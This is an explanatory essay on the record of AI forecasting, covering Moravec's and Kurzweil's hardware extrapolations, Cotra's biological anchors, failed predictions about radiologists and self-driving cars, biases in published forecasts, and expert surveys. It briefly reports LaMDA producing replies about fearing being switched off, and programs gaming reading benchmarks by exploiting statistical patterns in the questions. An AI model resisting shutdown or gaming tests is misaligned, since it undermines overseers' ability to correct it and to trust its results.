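In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to do a retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

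Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because he had no separate evidence for the thirtieth, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

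The rest is a short calculation:

date = now + doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

The logarithm is the number of times computing power must double to close the gap. Moravec wrote that a typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS. Matching the brain would take 200,000 times as much, or 17.6 doublings. The table shows the resulting dates for different estimates of the brain's computing power and different doubling times.

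| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 1 billion MIPS | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
| 100 billion MIPS | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the predicted date by only 3.3 doublings, or about five years if computer power doubles every 18 months, so the futurists could tolerate much ignorance about the brain. The doubling time matters much more. If it is 24 months instead of 12, Moravec's date is almost 18 years later, the same delay as if he had underestimated the brain's computing power 200,000-fold.

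Moravec believed computers were doubling in power every 12 months, but his forecast was more cautious than that pace implies. He expected computers as powerful as a brain to be in people's homes before 2030. He was about right on hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, does about 56 trillion calculations a second at standard precision. Moravec's figure for the brain was 100 trillion instructions a second, though the two units are not quite the same.

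Moravec also used computing power to explain why AI had disappointed people. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 AI researchers moved to cheaper machines as computers improved, so their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, roughly the power of an insect. Many of his colleagues scoffed at his dates and thought "a few centuries" more believable. The later success of neural networks, an idea from the 1950s that needed far more computing power, supports his side of that argument.

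He was less accurate about the order in which machines would acquire human skills. He compared growing computer power to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, with locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as the mountain peaks. Fluent conversation turned out to be much easier for machines than tidying a room.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the Singularity

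In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He relied on Moravec's earlier work for the trend in computer hardware. Like Good, he expected superhuman machines to design still better ones. He called the event the Singularity because existing ways of thinking about the future would no longer apply after it.

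A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His own thirty-year forecast, made in March 1993, ran out at the end of March 2023, about a week after the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Superhuman intelligence had not arrived by then, though his window still has four years left.

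Vinge also reported that a minority of experts at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a thousandfold of the brain's power. Another minority thought they might be ten billion times too weak, because single neurons might do far more than people generally believed. If computing power doubled every 18 months, hardware would match the brain in about 2007 by the first estimate and 2042 by the second. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, the Singularity might never come, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips and progress would level off first.

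The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the time computing speed per dollar took to double was shrinking. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that it had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He set out his reasoning in mathematical form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasoned that better computers help engineers learn how to build better computers, which by itself gives exponential growth, and that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate rises too.

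Kurzweil fitted a curve to a century of data on how much computing $1,000 buys. On that curve, $1,000 buys 10ˣ calculations per second, where x = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11. For 2023 this gives about 10¹⁶, his estimate of what it takes to simulate the brain's functions. He estimated that simulating every connection between neurons would take 10¹⁹. Because the curve steepens, it reaches that thousandfold higher figure by about 2031.

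Kurzweil's hardware forecast rose too steeply. The RTX 5080 does less than a hundredth of 10¹⁶ calculations per second at standard precision, and it falls several times short even with the least precise arithmetic that AI programs use. Kurzweil also knew that hardware would not be enough. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that the hardware forecast was widely accepted and that the controversial question was whether the software would exist.

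Kurzweil nevertheless gave dates for the whole achievement. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do." He put the Singularity at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument for that date, which again rests on hardware. He expected the computing power produced each year by the mid-2040s to be a billion times that of all human brains.

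### Legg's date

For more than two decades, Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, has predicted almost the same date for AGI. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that skeptics would deny it when it happened. On December 31, 2011, he gave a probability distribution with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

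People usually report this as a 50% chance by 2028. In the skewed distribution he chose, the median falls between the most likely year and the mean, so his 50% point was about 2027. In 2025 he still gave his "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028. In 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
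|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec: the brain's computing power in home computers | Before 2030 | Roughly met |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: AI that can do everything a person can | 2029 | Open |
| Legg: proto-AGI | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Legg: roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | Open |

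AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says this method has "a surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people were predicting at the time. That seems right, though the group's own forecasting model descends from the same method. *AI Futures Model* also repeats the claim that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010. Readers who checked his book dispute this, reporting that he forecast a personal computer with the power of a brain in about forty years, which is close to the dates he gave later.

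### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser had written his history, produced the most detailed version of the method. She asked when a developer could afford to train something like a brain, rather than when a computer could run one, as Moravec had, because training a neural network takes far more computing than using it. She was forecasting "transformative AI", a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

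*Grokking Bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains Cotra's method. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the number, so she used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Typical estimate of operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
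| A brain-sized network that learns from short tasks (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| A brain-like network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, medium tasks (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, long tasks (up to about 30 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computation in the evolution of animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
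| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's output. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

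By 2026 this forecast looked too slow. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, and with getting spending and chip prices about right. He traces the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her figure implies that algorithms become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 3 times. Over ten years that difference compounds to more than 4,000-fold. She also didn't account for companies running their training for longer.

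By a rough calculation, these errors make a difference of about 18 years. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor was 3 × 10³⁴. Her assumptions together imply that the effective computing available for training would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year and reach that anchor in about 2049. At the growth Epoch AI measured, a factor of 10.7 a year, it would reach the anchor in about 2031. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, and its date for AGI moved to 2030.

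Cotra had written that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress part of her model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a general system than on one well-defined test. Even the unadjusted rate, about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, would have been too low. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time how little evidence supported her estimate, though his main complaint was about chip prices.

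Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected to the whole approach, arguing that averaging guesses about something nobody understands does not produce knowledge, and that researchers would find a faster route than the one Cotra had modelled. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* takes his side. It points out that the evolution anchor consists mostly of the nervous activity of nematodes, which are tiny worms, and questions why anyone should trust the process that produced it. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the date. This addresses the arithmetic but doesn't explain why the process should be trusted.

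The same essay argues that the shift Yudkowsky expected did happen, when developers found that models did better with more computation spent on each answer. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander accepts that this shift happened but thinks it was too small to explain the model's error. His view is better supported, because correcting the measured growth rates alone brings the date forward by about twenty years.

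Cotra had changed her mind well before these arguments. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, written in August 2022, she moved her median forecast to about 2040. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough for AI to transform the world, and that this was an easier target than doing nearly all remote work. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. She later changed her forecasts again, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she reported that some of those she had made in January already looked too conservative in March.

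It is too early to tell whether the report's date is right. One of its definitions of transformative AI required the world economy to grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, and some people who accept that standard still consider a mid-century date reasonable. But algorithms have already improved faster than the report assumed.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He also said it might take ten years, though most retellings leave this out. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site, cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

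Townhall also quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. The first was that much of the cost of a scan is the radiologist's time, so when AI makes reading faster, scans become cheaper and doctors order more of them. If radiologists read scans twice as fast and hospitals do twice as many, the hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

Hinton also misjudged what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student, a physician who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, advise on which scan to order and carry out procedures such as biopsies.

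Hinton says machines are now taking over the work of interpreting scans. He said regulators had approved about a hundred AI systems for it, but that figure is too low, since the US Food and Drug Administration already listed several hundred for radiology in 2023. His technical forecast was therefore early rather than wrong, although approval does not show that a system can work without a doctor. His forecast about jobs failed. Townhall treats that failure as a reason to distrust calls for AI regulation, but one bad forecast about hospital staffing doesn't support that conclusion.

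### Self-driving cars by 2020

The promises about cars, by contrast, failed because the technology was late. In 2013 Nissan said it would sell affordable self-driving cars by 2020. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said he wanted his 11-year-old son never to need a driving license, which gave his team about four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels working as taxis in 2021. In April 2019 Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

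None of this happened on time. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. Argo AI, which Ford had come to rely on, shut down in 2022. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's taxi service.

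Even so, in October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix. It has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other American cities, and gave well over ten million rides in 2025. Baidu runs a large driverless service in China. Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee on board to monitor it.

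In late 2026, driverless taxis are an ordinary business in some cities, so people who said in 2020 that the technology was a fantasy were mistaken. But the taxis work only within areas that their operators have chosen and tested, and nobody can yet buy a car that will drive itself anywhere a person could. The promise of such a car for everyone is more than six years overdue.

### Gato and LaMDA

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind reported that Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks. Gato came closer than any earlier system to the proto-AGI that Legg had predicted for 2019, but it could not process sound and was mediocre at most tasks.

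A writer for The Next Web responded to Gato by arguing that people would never achieve AGI. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, replied on Twitter that the game was over and the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient. Marcus answered that making them bigger would not give them reliable reasoning. Later progress has supported de Freitas's view of how far this kind of system could go. But he was too quick to say that the main ideas were already in place, because gains since 2024 have also come from models that reason at length before they answer.

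The 2022 dispute over LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, was about whether it was sentient. In June the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the model, believed it was. He had published conversations in which its replies described a fear of being switched off. Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support his claim. The company dismissed him in July.

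Most AI researchers agreed with Google. A model that has learned from human writing, including a great deal of science fiction, will produce sentences about fearing death whether or not it feels anything, so the conversations could not settle the question. Lemoine made no claim about how many tasks LaMDA could do or how well. Much of the public first heard of large language models through this story about a machine that might be alive, five months before ChatGPT came out. Google's chatbot, Bard, ran on a version of LaMDA when it opened to the public in March 2023.

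## Why do predictions about AI go wrong?

No single explanation is likely to cover every failed prediction about AI, since Hinton misjudged a profession and the carmakers a technology. Critics have blamed mistaken ideas about intelligence, the kind of people who publish predictions, commercial motives and vague wording, mostly to explain why AI arrived later than predicted. A good explanation also has to account for the many forecasts of the last few years that underestimated how fast AI would progress.

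### Mistakes about intelligence

Mitchell traced overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. One is the belief that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, although its method of searching chess moves was of little use for anything else.

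People also tend to assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had spent a billion years perfecting perception and movement, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. A driver can tell in less than a second that a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and the difficulty of automating such judgments probably helps explain why driverless cars arrived later than predicted.

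Mitchell borrowed the name of another fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from Drew McDermott. He complained in 1976 that a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Mitchell found the same problem in the names of benchmarks. When programs outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the programs could often get high scores by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

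The last fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. On this view the body only supplies information and carries out orders, so a machine would need only enough computing power and the right software to be intelligent. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts depend on this assumption. Mitchell cites research suggesting that people build even abstract concepts on bodily experience, and that emotions are part of human intelligence.

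Progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened this last argument most. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. The systems that solved them had no bodies. The research Mitchell cites is about how people think, and a machine may reach the same answers in another way.

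The first-step fallacy is also a weaker criticism than it was. Mitchell's examples included a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", which now looks fair, since later models built on the same approach write software and prove theorems. Her criticism still applies to Deep Blue, but the idea of a first-step fallacy does not help anyone tell in advance which successes will lead to further progress.

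Moravec's paradox has held up better, although conversation, which Mitchell listed among the hardest things for machines, is now easy for them. AI is still much worse at physical work than at mathematics. The warning about names is as useful as ever for benchmarks, but it matters less when AI produces a proof that a computer can check, because the proof is valid whatever anyone calls the system that wrote it.

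All four fallacies lead to excessive optimism, so they can't explain forecasts that underestimated progress. In mid-2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell listed "conversational companions" among the technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. Her account would have helped a reader judge the promises about self-driving cars, but would have left them poorly prepared for the progress in language models.

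### Who publishes a date

Most early publications on AI do not discuss how fast the field would advance, and Muehlhauser thinks researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it. If so, the published record overstates how optimistic researchers were.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, for example by taking the middle of a range. They then tested two popular theories about such dates. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The theory that AI is always about twenty years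 away did better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the column they had used to identify experts recorded the basis for each prediction, such as a model or an expert's unexplained judgment. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

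| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups look different. He still thought that every group except "others" favored dates 10 to 25 years away. The 2012 paper also noted that current predictions resembled 15 that had already failed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, which excludes most long-range ones.

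AGI researchers may give earlier dates for human-level AI because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues. The median AGI researcher in the data was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. But the same gap would appear if AGI researchers knew something other AI researchers did not, and AI Impacts accepts that its data cannot rule this out.

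Even within one group, people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that an event ten years away makes a better book than one a century away because it is more alarming. Someone who writes about the world of 2050 and expects AI in 2070 may never mention it. The people who collect predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) before the end of 2029. The database counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

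The database also contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser sorted from an edited version, 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by the futurists of the 1990s, and 23 by people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the forecasts worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, had co-founded. A search by people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

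Surveys can show roughly how large these biases are, because people do not need a striking opinion to take part. AI Impacts found that surveys gave median dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, though it called the comparison rough. The median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years, when famous researchers had been promising AI in 20, which suggests the gap was larger in the early days. Selection therefore explains quite well why people remember the field as more optimistic than it was, but not why Simon and Minsky believed their own dates.

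### What predictors stand to gain

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty helps people who sell AGI. Hype about an ordinary product ends when customers try it, but "deep hype", his term for vague and distant promises to transform civilization, can attract money for many years because nobody can check it. A narrowly defined product such as insulin works or fails, while a company that promises AGI can change what it means by the term.

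He lists nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself, namely what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Uncertainty about dates is especially useful to promoters, because investors have to hurry if AGI may be close, and nobody can yet accuse the company of failing if it may be decades off. Researchers still disagreed about what OpenAI was trying to build when it raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. He also argues that talk of an "AGI arms race" with China helps to justify huge projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan, and lets companies influence the rules that govern them.

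Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned that AGI was imminent and wanted to slow it down gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the US government that it had to have the technology. The journalist Max Read, interviewed for CJR's *Q&A* (2025), said that reporters who announce that AGI is coming help the companies raise money, and advised them to stop using the term.

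These arguments explain how a vague promise can survive so long, but they do not show that the promise is false. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on statements by industry figures and does not compare them with what happened later. He suggests that the predicted dates often shift to suit funding rounds, but does not match any dates to rounds. Legg, one of the forecasters he cites, has hardly changed his predicted date since 2011.

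Company leaders have also made short-range forecasts that anyone could check. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, as Fore (2025) reported in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small anonymous scorecard, marks this forecast as missed. In August 2026 it listed four of five settled forecasts as missed. The other three misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

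Todd judged similar evidence much less harshly. He found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that it would have worked well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. The two verdicts are compatible because the scorecard counts a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd's rule is rough, but it is more useful for deciding how far to discount a company's claims.

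The carmakers had just as much to gain from optimism as the AI companies, but they missed their dates by years, while the AI companies mostly missed theirs by months. Commercial motives may explain why company leaders give early dates, but how far off those dates were depended much more on the technology.

### Why few long-range forecasts can be scored

A large set of old forecasts with known results would make it easier to choose between these explanations. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for one covering forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found no study that let him draw firm conclusions.

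Many forecasts were too vague to judge clearly. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asked whether that would include a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that beat people at chess. If chess was enough, Deep Blue made the forecast true, and otherwise it was probably false. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and it was a little too high.

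Even precisely worded forecasts can't be checked for calibration if forecasters leave out their confidence. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, since anybody can build a good record by predicting that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In most of the forecasting exercises Muehlhauser examined, nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

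The best evidence on forecasting comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who ran tournaments in which people gave probabilities for well-defined events. But most forecasts in his later tournaments were for events only one to six months away. His earlier study included questions about events up to 25 years away, but few of the forecasts for ten or more years ahead had come due when he published it in 2005.

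Forecasts of human-level AI also suffer from a lack of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research showing that experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Human-level AI would arrive only once, so nobody can practice predicting it. They also distinguished between "grind", which is progress through a lot of work and money, and "insight", which needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve a famous problem. Forecasts based on computing power treat AI as grind, but Armstrong and Sotala objected that forecasters often had not shown that no new insights were needed.

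People also claim to know more than they do. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers questions about AI and had them answer with ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was what share of the competitors in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. The ranges for this question were so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen within more than half of them, although anyone could have answered "between 0 and 100%". Carlini saw this overconfidence both in people who expected a great deal from AI and in people who expected little.

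### Reading a curve as a line

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress often did so because they misread benchmark scores. A typical benchmark has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A weak system solves only the easiest. As it improves, its score rises quickly while it learns to solve the medium questions, then slowly when only the hardest are left. The score therefore follows an S-shaped curve even if the system improves at a steady rate. Forecasters who extend the flat beginning of the curve as a straight line will expect far too little progress.

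It helps to convert scores into log-odds. If *p* is the share of questions a system gets right, then

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. On this scale the S-shaped curve becomes roughly a straight line, so equal steps stand for roughly equal amounts of progress.

| Change in score | Percentage points gained | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
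| 2% to 4% | 2 | −3.89 | −3.18 | 0.7 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | −2.20 | −1.99 | 0.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0.8 |

A score that rises from 2% to 4% gains as many percentage points as one that rises from 10% to 12%, but in log-odds the gain is more than three times as large and nearly equal to a rise from 10% to 20%. If a system kept improving at the same rate in log-odds, its next scores would be about 8%, 15%, 26%, 42% and 60%. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 14% at the step where the system reached 60%.

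Todd says he did not fully appreciate this when he made his early forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September 2026.

Forecasting is still hard on this scale. The best FrontierMath score in late 2024 was 2%, and OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%, according to Epoch AI. A year later it was about 41%. Extending the trend from 2% to September 2026 gives about 70% with a straight line and about 91% with log-odds, and the second figure is close to the real result. Extending it from 24% gives only a little over half with either method. Forecasters had to decide whether o3 was a one-time jump or part of a faster trend. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. Very low scores are also noisy, because 2% and 4% differ by only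 two answers on a test of 100 questions.

Shannon noticed the general problem in 1963. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that people extrapolate along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". Simon and Minsky, by contrast, were far too optimistic at the time. They had no measured trend to extrapolate and were guessing how far away the goal was.

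Other forecasts were too slow because people doubted that one ability would lead to another. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. Dreyfus and Mitchell recommend this kind of caution, but here it made his estimate too low.

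### What AI can do and what people do with it

A forecast about jobs depends on what machines can do and on how employers, customers and regulators respond. Altman told a conference in May 2026 that the industry had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Thubron in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

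Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of such jobs within five years and raise unemployment to as much as 20%. That deadline is still more than three years away, but he too has softened his tone. He now points out that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. That saves everyone's job only if customers want ten times as much of the work. If they want three times as much, the employer needs three workers instead of ten. Demand for scans grew enough to keep radiologists in work, but demand may not grow enough in other occupations.

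Other executives have changed their minds. The share of chief executives who expected AI to cause large staff cuts at their companies fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*. The economist David Autor suggested that executives may have noticed that the labor market was not collapsing, or realized that it was bad business to say their product would "destroy the economy". The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time. It also reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI, which supports Autor's first explanation.

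Workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters on a panel Todd joined had expected. But AI's effects on employment and economic growth lagged behind the leaders' warnings, as most of the panel had expected. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who said AI would improve very fast were clearly right, and he finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because of it.

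Some predictions go wrong because the technology is not yet reliable enough. In 2025 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. By July 2026 Ford had hired several hundred engineers because it was worried about the quality of its automated work.

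## What do surveys of experts say about when human-level AI will come?

Surveys avoid much of the bias toward early dates in published predictions, because the organizers also contact researchers who have said nothing in public. The 1972 poll was an early attempt, and several larger ones have followed since 2012. Across the surveys, the year by which respondents as a group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to 2061. Those dates depend heavily on whom the organizers asked, how they worded the question and how they combined the answers.

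### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked roughly 550 people in what year the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys set a higher bar, defining HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom had coined the term to avoid "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would associate the survey with one camp.

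Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. The median respondent gave 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, much later than the median, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past, and a few very late answers pulled the mean up. They also left out anyone who ticked "never", which 28 people did for the 90% question.

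The median of 2040 depends heavily on the replies of one group, the participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of the AGI conference participants, 65% replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

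The results were very different in 2006, when 123 people at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

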